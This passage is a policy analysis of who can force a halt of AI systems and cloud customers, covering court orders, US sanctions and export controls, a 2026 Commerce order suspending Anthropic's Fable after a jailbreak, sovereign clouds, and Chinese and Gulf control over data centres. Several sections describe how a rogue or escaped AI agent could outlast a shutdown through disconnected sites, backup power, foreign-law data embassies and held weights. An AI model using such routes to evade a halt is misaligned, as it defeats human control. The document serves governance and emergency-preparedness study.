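Amazon can cut off a customer without anyone outside the company agreeing. A court order needs the agreement of a judge, who has no stake in the customer's business or a rival's and requires sworn evidence. The court papers usually become public, and the customer can challenge the order. A court order also gives a company with its own AI laboratory a good answer to the accusation that it invented a safety concern to hurt a competitor.

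Critics worry that orders granted after a hearing with only the plaintiff present can harm innocent people. In 2010, Microsoft got a secret order against more than 270 domains that it linked to a hacker network. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy advocate, warned that such actions might become "a form of vigilantism that entangles innocent victims", as TheDomains (2010) reported. An Oregon man whose site was seized said he had done nothing illegal and wanted it back.

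Judges sometimes refuse part of a request. In a 2015 case, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Temporary Restraining Order & Order to Show Cause* granted only part of what Microsoft had asked for in an emergency request made without notice. But a judge can more easily spot an overbroad request than a technical mistake in the evidence, and No-IP's customers lost service because of a technical mistake. The later hearing often does not help either, because accused criminals rarely attend it.

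A one-sided hearing is probably an adequate check when a hospital has logs showing that an agent is inside its network and the order would stop a few dozen machines for a day or two. It is a poor check when a plaintiff wants to stop a frontier model because of disputed safety tests, because the judge would have to rely on the plaintiff's experts to interpret the tests without hearing from the people who know the model best.

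A judge has less reason to hear a request without the other side present when the target is a known developer than when it is an anonymous botnet operator who would move the servers if warned. A frontier developer has lawyers who could join a call within an hour. The main reason for secrecy would be to keep the AI agent from learning of the case, if it can read the company's email. The court could then phone the lawyers and tell them to keep the case off the company's systems.

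## When a government orders the cutoff

Federal officials can often order a company to cut off a customer without first persuading a judge, which a private plaintiff would have to do. Sanctions and export control laws let them forbid the company to serve that customer, sometimes with immediate effect, and the company can object only afterwards.

### How US law reaches a foreign customer

Sanctions target particular people, organizations and countries. Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the president broad powers once they declare a national emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury Department usually publishes the targets' names, and American companies must freeze the targets' property and stop doing business with them. A cloud provider would have to stop renting machines to a sanctioned customer.

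Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department can require a license to supply American technology, depending on where it is going, who will get it and how they will use it. These export controls still apply after the first sale, so a company in Malaysia that resells Nvidia chips may need US permission.

| | Sanctions | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, US companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States | Anyone, in any country, who handles the controlled technology |
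| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $250,000 before inflation adjustments, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher | $300,000 before inflation adjustments, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher |
| Maximum criminal penalty for a willful violation | $1 million and 20 years in prison | $1 million and 20 years in prison |

Companies can owe civil penalties even for honest mistakes. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $3.3 million because its software and services had reached customers in Russia, Iran and other places under US restrictions. The maximum penalty can be twice the value of the business involved. If a customer pays $15 billion a year, the maximum for one year's business is $30 billion.

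A German hospital that rents servers from Microsoft does not have to obey US sanctions, but Microsoft does. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) explains that Washington can therefore cut off the hospital without having any authority over it, and that a sanctions order overrides the contract. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) also protects a company from lawsuits over what it does in good faith to comply, but a provider that suspends a customer on its own judgment does not get that protection.

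Sometimes a government only has to threaten a cutoff. In February 2026 the Treasury Department proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. The next day, according to Chavez, MBaer withdrew its appeal against losing its Swiss license and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalized the measure.

These laws are less useful against a dangerous AI system that has no obvious foreign connection. IEEPA covers dealings in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so it gives the president little power over an American developer serving American customers. It may also be hard to sanction a program that nobody controls. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that conceals the source of cryptocurrency. The sanctions covered some blockchain programs that nobody could change or remove. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that those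 programs were not property, so the Treasury could not block them under IEEPA. A rogue model on rented machines might be different, because somebody owns the machines and probably the weights.

Export controls also have a gap. As of January 2026, Commerce did not treat cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), so a foreign company that could not buy an Nvidia chip might still be able to rent one. The House voted 369–22 that month to let Commerce regulate remote access, and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Commerce narrowed the gap in November with its license rule for data center chips, without waiting for the bill to pass.

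### The Criminal Court prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. In May, news outlets reported that Khan had lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted.

Microsoft told the UK Parliament that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to disconnect Khan. According to Chavez, Microsoft later corrected that testimony as inaccurate, after reporting indicated that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose Microsoft's service entirely. The court may have disabled Khan's account itself, but under threat of losing all its email.

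A cloud provider could use the same kind of threat against an AI developer. If confidential computing kept the provider from seeing which machines were running a dangerous model, it could tell the developer to find and stop every copy or lose its whole account. This would work only if the developer knew where all the copies were and valued the rest of its account more than the model. The provider would also have to trust the developer's word that it had stopped the model, or find a way to check.

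### Nayara Energy, July 2025

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49% of the company. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, and on July 22 Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft had restored the services by July 30, before the court decided the dispute.

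The United States had not sanctioned Nayara, and India does not recognize the EU's sanctions. Nayara argued that neither US nor Indian law required Microsoft to cut off service. EU sanctions do bind Microsoft's European subsidiaries and any business done partly in the EU, so Microsoft may have worried that its European operations helped supply the service. Microsoft doesn't seem to have explained its reasoning in detail.

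Cautious companies may therefore cut off customers whom the law does not clearly cover, because wrongly suspending a customer usually costs them less than violating sanctions. Nayara's quick recovery suggests that such a cutoff may not last if the customer can go to a local court. A provider with offices, staff and other customers in a country has good reason to avoid a fight with its courts. An Indian developer whose AI system had alarmed European officials might get its machines back the same way, even if the officials were right about the danger.

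### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. It limited Mythos to a small group of vetted organizations for defensive cybersecurity and released Fable to the public with stronger safeguards, including filters that block requests for help with hacking.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and cloud providers, soon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did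 that day. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so it is unclear who started the exchange. At least five other companies also called officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

The times below come mainly from Axios, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), which reproduces AWS's notice.

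| Date and time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable |
| June 12, 1:00 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a written order from the Commerce Department |
| June 12, 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke all access |
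| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable |
| June 26 | Commerce lets listed organizations use Mythos again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the remaining controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable to users worldwide |

After the phone call, Anthropic let the 90 minutes pass and kept arguing instead of taking the models down. Once it had a written order that threatened criminal and civil penalties, it took them down in less than five hours.

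The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic says that officials gave it few details of the threat and that the jailbreak was narrow.

Anthropic's later tests support its view of the jailbreak. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tested could write the same exploit code. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not affect. Some officials may have had other worries. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though the evidence was unclear and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

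### Why everyone lost access

Commerce's order required Anthropic to get a license before making the models available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. US citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using them. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

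Anthropic also needed help from cloud companies. AWS (2026) had offered its customers two ways to use Fable, including Bedrock, where Amazon runs the copies. About four hours after the order arrived, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. Other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, kept running. Anthropic later promised to re-enable Fable on Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry, which implies that those companies had withdrawn it too.

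A letter to one developer therefore led several competing cloud providers to stop offering Fable, without having to agree among themselves. It worked because the developer knew every company that offered the model and asked them all to stop. The providers had little reason to refuse, since they could keep selling other models, and continuing to offer Fable to foreign customers might have exposed them to penalties too.

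But the halt covered only customers' access. Anthropic kept the weights, and its American employees could presumably still have run the model internally. An order that blocks customers does little to limit the danger from a model used inside its developer's laboratory.

### Whether the order was legal

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for a particular export. The department has sent such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually naming specific buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of Anthropic's letter unprecedented.

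The letter relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. Yet the order covered all foreign nationals, including those from US allies, and did not identify the military-intelligence use, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

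A bigger problem is that using a chatbot may not count as an export at all. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign employee the model's weights probably qualifies, but an ordinary user receives only the model's answers.

Commerce took a narrow view of "release" in 2016, explaining that merely having potential access to technology was not enough. Its best argument for a broader view may be that distillation lets foreign companies copy much of a model's ability from its answers. Harvard Law Review argues that this is unconvincing because the rules already exclude a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer might work backward to the source code.

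In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some individual answers could count as controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build hacking tools that the export rules already cover. To justify blocking every foreign user on that theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop such answers. The evidence for that looks weak if ordinary models could do what the jailbroken Fable had done.

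Four House members, two from each party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling emerging technologies. They also asked whether it had tested other developers' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, argued that the order was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

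No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had lost access, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from much of the judicial review that federal agencies ordinarily face, so a challenger would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Another company that received such a letter would probably obey first too, because defying it and losing in court could bring criminal penalties.

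### How access returned

Commerce eased the order in stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos, including their foreign employees, and also allowed Anthropic's own foreign employees to use it (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). By then Anthropic was working with the government on a filter aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. The new filter blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

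The remaining controls ended on June 30, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not promise a hearing or define what would count as a breach.

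Customers had no part in these negotiations. The same article advises companies to cover government-ordered shutdowns in their contracts, because an 18-day outage is longer than those service credits cover but shorter than those that let a customer end the contract.

### A developer that refused

Anthropic was a cooperative target even though it strongly disagreed with the order. It is a large American company that had filed to go public, depends on other large American companies for computing, and had publicly argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had also complied quickly with a narrower request several weeks earlier, when officials asked it to end a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos.

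We can't tell from the June order what would happen if a developer ignored the letter. Prosecutors could charge the company and its executives, but that would not immediately turn off any machines. Commerce could use the same doubtful legal theory to write to Amazon, Google and Microsoft about the copies they offer to foreign customers. It would have much more trouble with the machines the developer rents for itself, because renting servers in Virginia to an American company is not an export, even on a broad reading of the law.

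The cloud companies might still act under their contracts. AWS, for example, could probably treat a developer's open defiance of a federal order as a liability risk. But the government would then depend on several providers choosing to act, and the developer would be resisting rather than helping them find every copy.

A developer that had already verified its users' citizenship or residence could also obey the letter without halting the model, by cutting off foreigners and continuing to serve Americans. The shutdown in June was global because Anthropic had no such verification system. Developers now have a strong reason to build one, which would make the next order less disruptive but also much less effective against a model that is dangerous no matter who uses it.

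An escaped copy would be harder to shut down because a government couldn't serve it with an order. Export controls could stop American companies from knowingly supplying chips to its host, but only after someone had found the host, and the chips already there would keep running.

### What sovereign clouds can prevent

The order alarmed governments that depend on American AI. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The European Commission had presented a package of laws on technological independence earlier in June. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the package was meant to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

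American cloud companies' main answer is the sovereign cloud, a service designed to give the customer or its government more control. According to Chavez, European residents operate Amazon's version, which Amazon governs separately from its other regions. Google offers several versions, including one that can run with no outside connection. Microsoft has promised customer-held encryption keys and European oversight of its European operations. It has also promised to challenge any order to suspend those operations, and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service.

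The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would go further by changing which companies can supply governments. It would sort cloud and AI services into four levels. The lowest would require infrastructure in the EU, and the highest would require control of the entire supply chain, free of foreign interference. Government agencies would have to use higher-level services for more sensitive work, which could mean replacing an American provider with a European one.

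| Response | What it could prevent | What it could not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign cloud with local staff | A quiet or instant cutoff from the United States | The American parent company obeying a US order |
| Disconnected cloud | Remote shutdown of machines already running | The loss of updates, support and replacement chips |
| Microsoft's legal pledge and Swiss code copy | A suspension that a court rejects; the immediate loss of existing software | A valid order; gradual decay without Microsoft's engineers |
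| Cloud and AI Development Act | A US order to the provider cutting off a sensitive government system | Restrictions on the American chips, software or models that a European provider still uses |

Microsoft's pledge depends on having time to go to court. Anthropic had less than five hours between receiving its order and taking the models down, and a judge probably would not have ruled by then. Moving an American model to a European company would not solve the problem either. A European host offering Fable in June would presumably have lost it too, unless it held its own copy of the weights and was willing to defy the US government.

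The same protections would make it harder to stop a dangerous system. If a rogue agent were running in a disconnected data center in Germany, an American provider such as Amazon could not switch it off remotely. German officials or the local operator would have to do it. That may be reasonable, since they would be closest to the machines, but anyone planning an emergency halt would need a way to contact them as well as the provider.

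### Chavez's proposal for binding Washington

Chavez doubts that Europe can solve the problem by buying alternatives, because the US government has the power to order a cutoff and most of the alternatives rely on American technology. He proposes that Washington limit its use of that power against allies and trusted partners, as long as they meet security commitments.

Under his rules, the government could cut off a partner only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, stealing model weights or a serious security breach. It would normally have to identify its legal authority and give notice and time to fix the problem. A full cutoff would be a last resort after measures such as slowing the service down, and even then AI systems supporting essential services such as health care would keep running. If the government was worried about a model's abilities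 rather than a particular customer, it would have to justify the breadth of its order and choose the narrowest order that would work.

The June order would probably have failed that test. Officials could have limited it to hacking-related uses or exempted allied institutions. They could also have given Anthropic days to build the new filter while the model stayed online.

Chavez would begin by writing the limits into deals under the American AI Exports Program, which supports sales of American AI abroad. The US government has already given the United Arab Emirates similar assurances about chips. Congress could later make the limits law, but until it did, a new administration could drop them and still have the power to order a cutoff. Breaking a public commitment would damage diplomatic relations, but a president who believed that a model was about to cause a disaster would probably accept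 that.

Chavez allows a faster procedure for true emergencies, but that exception would be hardest to apply to a dangerous AI system. An agent that can copy itself within minutes leaves no time for notice, and officials may not know at first which users or machines they can safely leave connected. They could delay a necessary halt by defining an emergency too narrowly, or allow another disputed jailbreak to qualify by defining it too broadly.

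## Who can order a halt in China and the Gulf

The Chinese government controls the country's power grid and telecoms, and has great influence over its private cloud companies. An American official who wants to halt an AI system, by contrast, has to find a law that applies and companies that will obey. In the Gulf, a state-backed company may own the building while an American company runs the machines and the US government controls the supply of chips.

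### Who controls China's machines

| Layer | Main companies | Who controls them |
|---|---|---|
| Private clouds | Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei | Alibaba and Tencent have public shareholders; Huawei says its employees own it |
| State clouds | China Telecom, China Mobile, China Unicom | The central government |
| Accelerators | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu design them; SMIC is the main Chinese manufacturer | Mostly private designers; state bodies are among SMIC's largest shareholders |
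| Internet links | China Telecom, China Mobile, China Unicom | The central government |
| Electricity | State Grid, China Southern Power Grid, Inner Mongolia Power | Central and regional governments |

State ownership is strongest in networks and electricity, which every data center needs. Private companies own much of the cloud and chip business, but private ownership gives them little protection from the state. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. In 2021, state bodies bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and got a seat on the subsidiary's board.

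China has promoted domestic accelerators partly because it distrusts American ones, as its complaint about Nvidia's H20 showed. Huawei can presumably switch off the chips in its own cloud, but there is no public evidence that it can disable chips it has sold. Chinese data centers also contain many Nvidia chips. A quick halt would therefore have to go through the cloud company, the network or the power supply, much as in the United States.

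### What Chinese law allows

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would probably lead the response to a rogue AI system. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It oversees the national computer emergency response center, CNCERT, and TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical AI standards.

China's Cybersecurity Law lets officials require network operators to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" to contain a cybersecurity incident, whoever caused it, according to a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The law also forbids anyone to knowingly give technical support to people who are attacking networks. If an AI agent on Alibaba's cloud were breaking into hospitals, Alibaba might break the law by continuing to serve the customer running it, whereas an American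 provider would usually have a contractual right to cut that customer off. Alibaba could argue that nobody is attacking the hospitals if the agent acted on its own, but officials could still require it to contain the incident.

Officials can also act before any harm occurs. If a provincial or national department finds that a network poses a fairly serious security risk, it can summon the head of the company that runs the network, and the company must fix the problem. This power could cover a dangerous model that has not yet attacked anyone, although the law was not written for that purpose and does not mention stopping a model or its chips.

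Under the law's most drastic power, the authorities can temporarily limit network communications in particular regions with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. China had done this before it wrote the law, cutting most of Xinjiang's internet access for about ten months after riots there in July 2009. A regional cutoff could protect an AI agent's victims outside the region, but the agent's chips would keep running.

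China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026. The amendment added an article on AI, raised fines and extended the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). But it did not create a kill switch for AI, because it left network operators' obligations unchanged, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*. The fines are modest for a large cloud company. Even when a failure disables the main functions of critical infrastructure, a company can be fined at most 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. The law also allows a company's operating license to be revoked for some violations, which would hurt it much more.

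The law also requires network operators to verify the identities of many of their users, which would help officials find out who rented a machine. A similar US rule, proposed in 2024, seems never to have taken effect.

### AI in the national emergency plan

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 includes "AI security" among many things that officials should monitor, along with earthquakes, infectious diseases and unusual financial activity (Zhengzhou Daily, 2025). The plan does not list AI as a type of emergency. A runaway agent would probably count as a cybersecurity incident, which the plan assigns to the CAC.

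The plan gives officials broad powers to suspend business and production, where the law allows, when an emergency looks likely, and to requisition private property during one. Officials also have instructions to escalate quickly when an event is unlikely but extremely dangerous. They could cite these powers to close a data center, but the plan includes no procedure for doing so. Its only instructions for State Grid are about keeping the power on.

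Responsibility could also be unclear at first. A provincial government normally leads the response to a major emergency. If the emergency crosses provincial borders, the provinces must work together or a higher authority must take over. A model running in Alibaba data centers in several provinces would raise this problem immediately.

### What the state has already shut down

China has cut off electricity to computing sites because of what they were computing, a power American utilities don't have over AI. On June 18, 2021, during a national crackdown on cryptocurrency mining, officials in Sichuan told power companies to stop supplying 26 suspected mining projects within two days. Yet some miners evidently stayed in business or came back. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell to zero that July but recovered to about a fifth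 by September. Hiding a few AI servers would be easier than hiding mining on that scale.

Chinese AI companies have also restricted their products simultaneously. During the national college entrance exam in June 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the startup Moonshot disabled features that could answer questions from photographs of the test. They said they were protecting the exam's fairness, and it is unclear whether officials had ordered the restrictions. In the United States, an agreement among competitors to limit their products would at least have worried lawyers. The companies knew the exam dates well in advance, though, and they kept their models running.

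*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early 2026 central regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw, an openly published AI agent, at state companies and government agencies. CNCERT had warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators can tell state employees not to use a program much more easily than they can find every private copy of it.

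New rules on humanlike AI led to a larger shutdown that July. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would disable personalized agents in Doubao and Qwen by July 15, the day the rules took effect. The CAC had published the rules in April, so the companies had about three months to prepare. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June. According to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026), the rules cover services that imitate human traits for sustained emotional interaction, but not workplace assistants or customer service bots. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry observer who said the companies might also want to spend less on a product with limited commercial prospects.

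Chinese regulators routinely close down smaller AI products. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026, they acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, according to a July report by Xinhua, the state news agency. They also removed nine open-source datasets. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that regulators had dealt with another 2,400 websites and apps by September as part of the campaign. Most of the violations concerned false information, sexual or violent content, impersonation, missing labels or unregistered models.

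These cases are good evidence that Chinese companies withdraw a product when the state tells them to, but much weaker evidence that the state could find and stop a capable AI agent that was trying to keep running. None of them involved halting a frontier model everywhere at short notice.

### Whether China has rehearsed a halt

In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for ensuring that humanity can "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In a July 2026 speech published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers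 warn about.

The written preparations are less specific. TC260 issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025, covering preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, such as data leaks and cyberattacks, and rank them partly by the importance of the affected service and the size of the losses, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Zhang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that measures to prepare for an AI catastrophe "remain underdeveloped", and that existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They suggest that compute providers watch for rogue AI copying itself and cut off the hardware it needs, but they present this as a proposal rather than an existing requirement for Chinese providers.

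TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) pays more attention to loss of control. It has an appendix on managing the risks of agents, and its preface warns that AI's ability to improve itself could outrun human control. Companies do not have to follow the framework, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), expects regulators to assess companies against it. An organization close to the CAC has also proposed international procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting models, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*.

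The police have found that companies often fail to enforce even existing rules internally. In 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau organized nationwide inspections of registered AI models and services. It reported in December that most operators focused on preventing their models from producing improper content and could not show that they controlled what happened to the models' output and data. The most common form of false compliance was to buy security equipment without using it and announce rules without applying them, according to 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026).

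The Cybersecurity Law requires regular drills for cybersecurity emergencies, and the national plan also requires drills. There seems to be no public account of a drill in which Chinese cloud companies practiced halting a frontier model. China may have held one in secret, but the police findings are a reason not to assume so.

### Who holds each switch in Abu Dhabi

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. American officials worried that G42 might pass technology to China, so the deal included binding security commitments. Microsoft said it could impose financial penalties for violations and enforce them through arbitration in London. The threat of penalties could deter misuse, but arbitration would be far too slow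 to stop a runaway system.

In May 2025, the two governments announced a broader partnership and plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Chavez writes that the partnership added security standards, audits and joint oversight, and that its terms so far mostly protect American technology from diversion to others. The terms do not seem to include a procedure for an emergency halt.

Stargate UAE is a planned 1 GW part of that campus. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. The contracts are not public, so this table shows the likely division of control.

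| What someone could cut off | Who probably controls it | Which government can give the order |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | OpenAI | United States |
| Servers and customer accounts | Oracle and OpenAI | United States; the UAE through staff on site |
| New chips, spare parts and updates | Nvidia | United States |
| The building and its backup power | G42 | UAE |
| Grid electricity | Abu Dhabi's state-controlled utilities | UAE |
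| Internet links | State-controlled telecoms | UAE |

A foreign customer, such as an Indian bank, controls none of these. It can stop using the site or keep a copy of its data elsewhere, but its government would have to ask Washington or Abu Dhabi to halt a dangerous model there.

### If Washington orders a halt and Abu Dhabi objects

Suppose the Commerce Department decides that an OpenAI model at Stargate UAE is dangerous and orders OpenAI and Oracle to stop it. The UAE objects because its hospitals and ministries depend on the model.

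Both operators are American, so they would probably obey a US order to halt. OpenAI could withdraw the model and Oracle could stop the servers remotely. If they moved as quickly as Anthropic did in June 2026, the UAE might not have time to stop them. Its courts would also have less influence than India's had when Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, because this time the order would bind the companies directly.

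Emirati officials could respond by cutting the site's connections abroad to block commands from the United States, and by ordering on-site staff to leave the machines on. OpenAI's local employees would then have to disobey either the company or the Emirati government. Under the earlier assumptions about chips and power, 200 MW could run about 11,000 copies of the model.

How long those copies lasted would depend largely on who held the encryption keys. If a server needed a key from OpenAI's American systems each time it loaded the weights, it could not reload the model after a restart, and the number of copies would gradually fall. If G42 had a usable copy of the weights, it could keep the model running indefinitely. Even if Washington stopped OpenAI's model, the UAE could keep using the data center to run another, such as one that a Chinese developer had published openly.

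After that, Washington would have to rely on slower measures. It can revoke an export license "in whole or in part, without notice", as Chavez points out, but doing so does not turn off chips already installed.

Washington might also hesitate to take such measures. It has promised the UAE continued access to chips as long as the UAE follows the security terms, and officials called the promise "ironclad" after a meeting in spring 2026. Chavez stresses that the promise isn't a law, but thinks breaking it without a convincing reason would hurt the United States. After the Anthropic order, some G7 leaders reportedly discussed a way for trusted partners to regain access, so the UAE could expect some sympathy if it complained about a broad cutoff.

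If instead the UAE wanted a halt and Washington objected, the UAE would have a much stronger position. It could cut the electricity, close the internet links and send people in to turn off the generators. No American export rule could keep the site running. Each government can therefore stop an OpenAI model at the site fairly easily. The danger is greatest when the host has its own copy of a model and wants to keep using it.

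### Saudi Arabia, Humain and foreign law

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, created the country's main AI company, Humain, in 2025. The fund also holds majority stakes in the national electricity company and the largest telecom company. A Saudi order to halt a site owned by Humain could go through companies with the same majority shareholder, much as a Chinese order could.

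Humain has a partnership with Nvidia, according to EnterpriseAM. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If each GB300 matches about 2.5 H100s, either company could run about 5,500 copies of a model with that many chips. No American company could remotely stop the servers at a site that Humain both owned and operated. The US government could threaten to withhold more chips or impose sanctions, but it would need Saudi help to stop the servers quickly. It would have more control at a Saudi site that Amazon operated.

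Saudi Arabia has also proposed letting foreign law apply inside some data centers. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would create "data embassies". Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes these as private data centers that host a foreign entity's data and services under a foreign country's laws. In one version, the foreign government would be the sole operator, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* reports that the draft also covers foreign technology companies. CMS's undated legal guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, says the draft has not become law.

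A data embassy could make a halt harder. If a rogue agent were running in a French data embassy in Riyadh, Saudi officials might need permission from Paris to enter. They could cut the electricity from outside, but backup power would keep the agent running. The 1961 treaty that protects ordinary embassies might not cover data embassies, so the two countries would need to agree on the rules in advance. The draft would also give a foreign government 120 days to retrieve its data after an agreement ended. That would protect a country's records in a diplomatic dispute, but it would also allow ample time to move a dangerous model's weights. An agreement could avoid both problems by allowing an emergency shutdown while preserving the stored data.

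### How the three arrangements compare

| | United States | China | Gulf site with an American operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours if the developer cooperates; much slower if officials lack a suitable law | Potentially hours, but no known case involves a frontier model | Hours if either government acts on its own; uncertain if they oppose each other |
| Independent checks | Courts, Congress and the press, though often only afterwards | Few; courts and news media answer to the Communist Party | Few locally; the other government can object or investigate |
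| If the state wants its own system to stay on | Companies can refuse to help, and lawmakers or courts may intervene | Few people inside the country could overrule the leadership | Washington can cut off American services and supplies |

State direction would solve several problems that make a halt difficult in the United States. Beijing could order Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei to act at the same time without worrying about antitrust law. It could tell State Grid to disconnect a site and have police turn off the generators before the model had harmed anyone. No company would have to decide alone whether to give up its largest customer. If a system could copy itself within hours, these advantages might matter more than giving its developer a hearing.

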